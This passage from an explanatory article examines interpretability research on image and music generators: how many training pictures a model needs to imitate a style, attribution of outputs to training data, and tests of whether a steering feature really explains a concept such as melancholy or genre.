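4. They scored how similar the generated pictures were in style to the artist's training pictures.
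5. They sorted the artists by count and used an algorithm to find where the average score jumped.

For example, suppose artists with 20, 60 and 110 pictures score 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20, while artists with 300, 900 and 5,000 score 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54. The scores jump somewhere between 110 and 300 pictures.

The 2024 version put the threshold at 200 to 600 pictures, a range that also covers human faces. Its conclusion that models can't imitate anything with fewer than 200 pictures contradicts its own results, which include thresholds of 112, 185 and 198 for art styles. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, revised the overall range to 200 to 700. The art-style thresholds changed as follows:

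| Model | Classical, 2024 | Classical, 2025 | Modern, 2024 | Modern, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 112 | 304 | 198 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 112 | 302 | 198 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 | 330 | 241 | 292 |
| An earlier latent diffusion model | not tested | 416 | not tested | 412 |

The threshold for classical artists nearly tripled between the original and revised versions of the study, even though both tested Stable Diffusion 1.1. The revised version compared the generated pictures with only the ten most similar training pictures instead of all of them, and averaged the threshold over 1,000 random samples of artists. These changes probably explain the increase, which means the threshold depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

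The margins of error in the revised study, such as 304 ± 2, also make its estimates look more precise than they are. For celebrities' faces, the table gives 399 ± 3, but a plot of the same result gives 399 ± 85. The smaller margin appears to be the larger one divided by the square root of the number of samples ($85/\sqrt{1000} \approx 2.7$). By the same calculation, ± 2 for an art style means the threshold typically varied by about 60 pictures from sample to sample.

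Two tests give some support to the general approach. In the 2024 version, an art expert rated pictures in 20 styles, and the ratings agreed with the estimated threshold for 95% of them. For the revision, the researchers trained models on varying numbers of pictures of new concepts, and the thresholds they found were within 10% of their estimates.

A count for one artist can still be badly wrong. Gustav Adolf Mossa appeared to have only 19 pictures, but 15,850 more had captions with just "Mossa". The method also assumes that every artist's style is equally easy to learn. A painter who resembles many others may need fewer pictures, because the model can learn much of the style from theirs. The revised study therefore says that its estimates apply to art styles as a group and can't give a threshold for van Gogh in particular.

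### Tracing one output to its training examples

Training-data attribution means trying to identify the training examples that influenced a particular picture or clip. The simplest method, a similarity search, ranks the examples by how close their embeddings are to the output's. The search doesn't require access to the generator, but it finds examples that resemble the output, whether or not they influenced it.

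*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) defines influence by what happens without the examples. A set of training pictures is influential if a model retrained without them can no longer reproduce the output. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the method makes the model forget the output instead:

1. Measure how well the model predicts the noise in each training picture. This is the picture's loss, $L(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
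2. Adjust the weights until the model has unlearned the generated picture, while changing the rest of its abilities as little as possible. Call the new weights $\theta'$.
3. Measure the loss on every training picture again.
4. Rank the training pictures by how much their loss rose, $L(x;\theta') - L(x;\theta)$.

Researchers can trace an output to its training data by making the model unlearn that output, then ranking the training pictures by how much the model's loss on each one rises. A training picture and an output that depend on the same weights should be forgotten together. If the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.16 for one Rembrandt portrait and from 0.12 to 0.13 for another, the first ranks higher. To check the ranking, the researchers removed the top pictures from the training data and retrained the model, which then failed to generate the original output. Choi and colleagues (2025) have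 since applied unlearning to a music generator.

### Testing attribution on music with known sources

Nobody knows which training examples influenced most outputs. *TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) created a test with known sources by fine-tuning three music generators on a few clips at a time. Each of the 648 resulting models learned to associate a made-up name with one melody, instrument, musician or genre. Yu and Liu then generated music with prompts such as "a rock song by [V] musician", where [V] is the made-up name, and searched for the source clips among 228,000 unrelated ones.

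The table shows the share of source clips that a similarity search placed in the top ten, averaged over four encoders and the three generators.

| What the clips had in common | Source clips found |
|---|---|
| Instrument | 46.5% |
| Musician | 30.5% |
| Melody | 23.9% |
| Genre | 10.1% |

Yu and Liu attribute the low figure for genre to genre being abstract, since no single property of the sound defines it. The test may also be partly responsible. The generators could already produce music in common genres before fine-tuning, so three extra jazz clips may have had little influence on the output. If the 228,000 other clips include a lot of jazz, a search could return ten good examples of jazz and still score zero. The researchers know which clips they used for fine-tuning, but the test doesn't measure how much each one influenced the output.

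The result also depends on the generator. The search found 48.7% of the sources for Stable Audio Open but only 14.0% for AudioLDM 2, perhaps because Stable Audio Open stays closer to the clips it was fine-tuned on.

### Checking attribution when the sources are unknown

Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, look for a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is that a method ranks the training music in the same order for every output. For $T$ outputs, they compute

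$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j \neq j'} |C_{jj'}|$$

where $C_{jj'}$ is the correlation between the training clips' scores for outputs $j$ and $j'$. A value near 1 means that the output hardly affects the ranking. At one stage of an audio generator, a method that compares gradients had a $\kappa$ of 0.997, so it credited almost the same music for all 7,148 outputs.

The researchers tested $\kappa$ and three related measures on a model that generates piano music as notes. Repeated retraining of that model had already shown how accurate four attribution methods were. They report that all four measures ranked the methods in the same order as retraining did, but in their table this is true only of $\kappa$ and one other measure. With four methods, a random ranking would match the retraining order one time in 24. A low $\kappa$ also doesn't show that a method is accurate, because a method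 that picked tracks at random would get one too.

*ARIA* also shows how much a similarity search depends on the encoder. The main pattern in the rankings was closely related to timbre and harmony for the music-analysis model MERT, but less so for CLAP. A researcher can therefore trace the same generated clip to different "sources" depending on the encoder.

Researchers can test influence more directly by deleting data. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, fine-tuned MusicGen and InspireMusic on 30,000 ten-second clips and generated 480 outputs from genre and instrument tags. Their methods score a training clip by comparing its gradient with the output's. A gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to fit the clip or output better. A high score suggests that learning from the clip made the output more likely.

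The researchers divided each score, after standardising it, into three parts:

$$z = z_{\text{global}} + z_{\text{group}} + z_{\text{specific}}$$

Suppose a training clip has influence scores of 3 and 2 for two outputs in one group, and 1 and 0 for two outputs in another. The average of all four scores is 1.5, which is the global part. The first group's average is 1 point higher, which is the group part. The score of 3 therefore consists of 1.5 for influence on all outputs, 1 for additional influence on the group and 0.5 for influence on that output alone.

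To test each part, the researchers removed the 3,000 clips that scored highest on it, fine-tuned the model again and compared the result with that of removing 3,000 random clips. In every case, the outputs that the removed clips were supposed to influence became less likely on average. But the effects were small. In the smaller MusicGen model, removing the clips with the highest specific scores for a prompt lowered the probability of each audio token by up to about 0.7% more than for other outputs in the same group. The experiment also left the models' original training data untouched, and the models had presumably already learned a good deal about genre from it.

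The groups came from the attribution scores, so outputs in the same group depend on similar training clips. Two outputs from the same group had the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The groups should match the genres more closely if the model relied mostly on jazz recordings to interpret the word "jazz". Han and colleagues interpret the groups as the model's own categories of style. The genre labels may also be too crude, because the researchers took each one from the first tag in the prompt, although a track can have several.

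### Genres and traditions with little data

A generator has less to learn from when a genre or artist is rare in its training data. *Missing Melodies* (2024) reports that popular music datasets contain little music from the Global South, and that generators asked for Indian classical or traditional Middle Eastern music often use Western scales and rhythms instead. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) compares generated music from traditions around the world and finds that models have difficulty with regional genres and that some of the results are closer to pop and rock.

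This is to be expected from a model that predicts averages. If a genre's name appears only a few times in the training data, the model learns little about what it means, and the prediction depends more on the other words in the prompt and on what is common in the data. However, automatic comparisons can exaggerate the effect. An encoder trained mostly on Western music might place even an authentic regional recording close to pop, so listeners who know the tradition need to judge the results.

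The evidence for pictures concerns individual artists more than whole traditions. Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 training pictures for van Gogh, but only 12 for the Armenian painter Panos Terlemezian and 9 for the Georgian painter David Kakabadze. Both counts are far below the estimated threshold, so Stable Diffusion would probably respond to either name with a painting in a more common style. Spelling could account for part of the gap, since these names may be spelled several ways in captions. The researchers also chose artists to cover a wide range of counts, so their sample doesn't measure how well LAION covers Armenian or Georgian art as a whole.

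### What training data can't explain

Most leading developers don't publish their training data. Verma and colleagues could therefore study only a few older image models, and nobody outside OpenAI or Suno can count how often "melancholy" or "jazz" appears in the captions used to train their current systems. Outsiders can search public collections for works that resemble an output, but a match doesn't prove that the developer trained on that work. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) describes another approach to attribution in music, in which the system records the music it uses as input for each generation. These records show where a reference track came from, but not which works the model learned from in training.

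Even a correct list of influential examples doesn't show what the model learned from them. If the list for the Rembrandt cow consists of 50 portraits, they may have contributed the dark background, the clothes, the texture of the paint or all three. *ARIA* tries to narrow this down for music by testing whether the top-ranked tracks are unusually similar to one another in rhythm, harmony or timbre. But tracks with similar timbres may also share a tempo or a mood, and the generator could have learned any of these from them. To find out which, researchers would have to change one property of the influential examples, for instance by slowing the recordings without altering their timbre, then retrain the model and see whether the output changes.

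## Testing whether an explanation holds

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in an image generator that is active on rainy streets and lonely figures, and calls it the melancholy feature. The label is only a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by changing the feature and checking whether the pictures become more or less melancholy. The same kind of test applies to a layer that supposedly carries genre.

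### Six tests

A good explanation of how a generator makes pictures melancholy should pass six tests, each with its own kind of failure:

1. It predicts new outputs. The explanation fails if the feature is as active for "a cheerful street in the rain" as for "a melancholy street".
2. Removing the part removes the concept. This fails if "a melancholy harbour" looks just as sad with the feature switched off.
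3. Inserting the part produces the concept. This fails if adding the feature to "a harbour" brings fog, but viewers don't find the picture any sadder.
4. Other content stays as it was. This fails if the boats disappear or the harbour becomes a graveyard.
5. A random direction of equal size does less. This fails if pushing the activations in a random direction makes the harbour look equally sad.
6. The result carries over to other prompts, seeds and models. This fails if the feature works for harbours but not for portraits.

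The second and third tests can disagree for good reasons. As with layers, the model may have more than one way to put a concept into the picture. A feature can also be necessary but not sufficient. Removing low light might spoil the melancholy of a scene, but adding it to a beach scene only makes it look like evening. An explanation should therefore specify whether the model needs the part to produce the concept or can merely use it.

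All six tests also need a judge that had no role in choosing the feature, because a classifier that both selects the feature and scores the results can make the same mistakes in both steps.

### Responding to a concept and producing it

Researchers usually label a feature from the examples that activate it most, which show what the feature responds to. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether features also affect the output of Gemma 2 language models. They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens the feature should promote. Their input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20.

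For the output score, they strengthened the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience,":

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it a lot made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third.

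*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a 2026 study of language models, makes a similar distinction between labels that describe when a feature is active and labels that describe what it causes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model towards it.

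The output score doesn't transfer directly to pictures, because a diffusion model has no output vocabulary. A researcher could instead strengthen a feature while the model generates an image from a plain prompt such as "a room", then ask people what mood they see. Singh and colleagues did something similar in MusicGen, and most of the features they tested failed.

### When simple methods win

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in the activations of two Gemma 2 models and steering towards them. An AI judge rated each steered response from 0 to 2 on including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2, for instance, give

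$$\frac{3}{1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2} = 1.5$$

while a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which learns small edits to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Average differences | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
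| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was almost the best method at detecting concepts but the worst in this table at steering, so a direction that detects a concept reliably can evidently be a poor way to produce it. Choosing sparse autoencoder features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering.

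But the ranking may not hold for music. Joe and colleagues changed the genre of MusicGen's output with probe directions, and in ACE-Step, sparse autoencoder features scored slightly higher than average differences did.

Arad and colleagues later improved the results for sparse autoencoders by dropping features with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold improvement on this benchmark, which is about right compared with the scores that Wu and colleagues published. But compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another (1.2 times).

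In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags that Stack Exchange users had given their posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. This brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. They add that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

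Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the poor results of sparse autoencoders come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer towards it. Sparse autoencoders have done better when the task is to find the concept, as when researchers ask which concepts predict clicks on news headlines or what a language model represents while adding numbers. Peng and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones.

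This is a good defence of using sparse autoencoders to explore a model. But a feature found by exploration still has to pass the removal and insertion tests before a researcher can use it to explain what caused a particular song to come out as it did.

### Changing the dress without changing the room

Xu and colleagues steered pictures towards requests such as "red dress", then measured how much closer the dress came to the request and how much the rest of the picture changed. They compared steering with rewriting the prompt while keeping the same starting noise. The table shows both measures multiplied by 1,000.

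| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | SANA-Sprint: outside change | Nitro-1-PixArt: gain | Nitro-1-PixArt: outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 |
| Reference direction from the target picture | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 |
| Best single feature | 33.4 | 166 | 22.6 | about 55 |

On SANA-Sprint, steering with the best single feature achieved 88% of the gain from rewriting the prompt, with 42% as much change outside the object. In language models, prompting easily outperformed steering, but here it disturbed the rest of the picture much more. The comparison gives steering an advantage, though, because the researchers applied the feature only inside the object's outline, while a prompt affects the whole picture.

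Stronger steering can also do damage without any benefit. In one example, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the request but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the image.

Styles and moods usually affect the whole picture, leaving no unaffected region to measure. The researcher therefore has to decide in advance what should stay the same, such as the number and position of boats in a harbour or the melody and lyrics of a song.

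### Random directions

Steering can change a model's output even when the direction is random. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe to steer a language model towards or away from a category labelled "SOCIAL". At one steering strength, steering away from the category with the probe lowered its measured share by 24.4 percentage points compared with no steering. A random direction lowered it by 6.6 points, so it could account for about a quarter of the drop.

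One random direction is a limited control, a limitation acknowledged in the study. A feature's direction that was no better than random would still beat a single random direction half the time, but it would beat every one of 50 random directions only one time in 51. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used 50 random directions at its main steering strength.

The most steerable features that Singh and colleagues found in MusicGen passed this test with listeners. The closest equivalent for images is a test by Xu and colleagues, who tried to suppress each style with features for other styles and rarely succeeded.

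This control is particularly important for mood, because a random push might blur a picture or dull its colours, and viewers could easily read that as gloom.

### Plausible features from random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether interpretable features show that a network has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They scored the features much as Shabalin and colleagues did in FLUX, by having an AI model describe each feature and then testing the description.

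In smaller models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. In the largest model, the scores for the two versions overlapped, and they dropped almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Many features may therefore reflect structure in the text that even a random network passes on.

In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random networks mostly continued to respond to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are as well as how easy they are to describe.

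Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they fixed all the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. Their partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the activations in that way works, but not that the autoencoder has found a unit the model uses.

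They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but they recovered mostly the common directions. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of all the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Tinaz and colleagues used TopK autoencoders for Stable Diffusion, but even these could miss a mood that rarely appears in the training pictures.

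Nobody appears to have published the random-network comparison for an image or music generator. A random network can't generate pictures, but researchers could feed it noisy versions of real ones and train an autoencoder on its activations. Those activations would probably still reflect the colour and texture of each patch, so a feature for muted blue could look meaningful even though the network had learned nothing. Features for style and mood may therefore need this control more than features for objects such as hats.

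The image studies have a safeguard against showing only the best examples. Surkov and colleagues show an effectively random sample of features for each block they studied in SDXL Turbo, along with the effect of changing them. Readers can use these samples to estimate how common clear features are, but not to tell whether those features come from training.

### One interface for several methods

Running all six tests on a claim about an image generator usually requires combining separate tools. For example, the Diffusion Lens covers the text encoder, and Patch Explorer covers individual attention heads. Prakash and colleagues attribute this fragmentation partly to the structure of diffusion systems, where researchers can intervene in the text encoder, the denoising network or the decoder, and at many denoising steps. Language model researchers already have widely used shared libraries, such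 as TransformerLens and NNsight.

*DreamReader* puts four kinds of experiment behind one interface:

- localisation, which scales, switches off or corrupts parts of the model to see which matter
- steering
- stitching, which trains a small network to translate activations from one model or component to another
- training sparse autoencoders and editing their features

Researchers record the model version, the seeds and the exact intervention for each run so that others can repeat it. Stitching also helps with the sixth test. In one demonstration, researchers translated a steering direction from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for use in the original model.

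In another demonstration, the result depended on the prompt. The researchers trained LoReFT on about 1,000 examples to add spectacles to SDXL Turbo's images, and applied it to different parts of the U-Net. It worked in the early blocks for a picture of Simba, but worked best in the late blocks for Jack Sparrow. Someone who tested only Jack Sparrow might conclude that the late blocks control spectacles. The late-block edits also changed the pictures most overall, with an average LPIPS of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the other two regions.

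These demonstrations cover only U-Nets and only images. The standard outputs listed for the four workflows don't include random directions or random networks, so users would have to add those controls themselves.

### "SDXL renders Rembrandt partly by dressing the subject"

This claim rests mainly on the heat map of the clothed cow, and it has yet to pass any of the six tests.

The prediction test would be easy to run. It needs subjects that don't normally wear clothes, since a person would probably be dressed anyway. A researcher could generate 20 kinds of animal using prompts that name Rembrandt, another portrait painter of the period, such as Frans Hals, or no artist, with the same seeds for each, and count the clothed animals. If the animals were clothed as often with Hals's name as with Rembrandt's, the clothes would have more to do with old portraits than with Rembrandt.

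For the removal test, the researcher could withhold Rembrandt's name from the three SDXL layers that Basu and colleagues linked to style. If the brushwork disappeared but the clothes remained, the name would be affecting brushwork and clothes through different layers.

The verdict is that the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about one picture. It isn't yet an established fact about how SDXL interprets Rembrandt.

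### "Two layers of ACE-Step carry genre and mood"

This claim has much better evidence. It passes the insertion test across many prompts and seeds, and two other music generators also have a few dominant layers, though in different places.

However, the researchers didn't run the removal test, which would mean withholding concepts from those two layers alone, so it's unclear whether the model needs those layers. For mood, steering the other layers worked almost as well, and no listeners judged the results.

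The claim holds for genre if "carry" means that the words have their main effect in the two layers. For mood, the evidence shows only that these layers can introduce it. The evidence doesn't show that the layers turn the words into rhythm or harmony for either genre or mood.

### What outsiders can test on closed systems

Outsiders can change the prompt given to a commercial generator, such as Suno or ChatGPT's image tool, and study the output. This is enough for the prediction test and for checking whether a result carries over to other prompts and products. However, outsiders can't remove or insert a layer, attention head or feature.

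An invented name can partly replace the random-direction control. If "a cow in the style of Remvald" comes out as dark and old-fashioned as the Rembrandt version, any name that sounds like a painter's may produce the effect.

If the system doesn't let users fix the seed, they need more outputs. Suppose the true share of dark pictures is 50% for both of two prompts, and a researcher generates 50 pictures for each. The difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

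$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} = 0.10$$

so a gap of up to about 20 percentage points could easily be chance.

Hidden rewriting, which is possible in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, is harder to deal with. If a user deletes "melancholy" but the system adds "overcast" and "solitary", the picture may stay sad because of words the user can't see.

Developers' 2026 publications don't remove these limits. OpenAI's system cards reveal little about how its image models work, and Suno and Udio launched without technical reports. The reports on Qwen-Image-2.0, Stable Audio 3 and ACE-Step 1.5 disclose more about design, but readers can't tell from a design what a trained network does with the word "melancholy". Finding out takes experiments on the weights, which outsiders can run only if the developer releases the weights.
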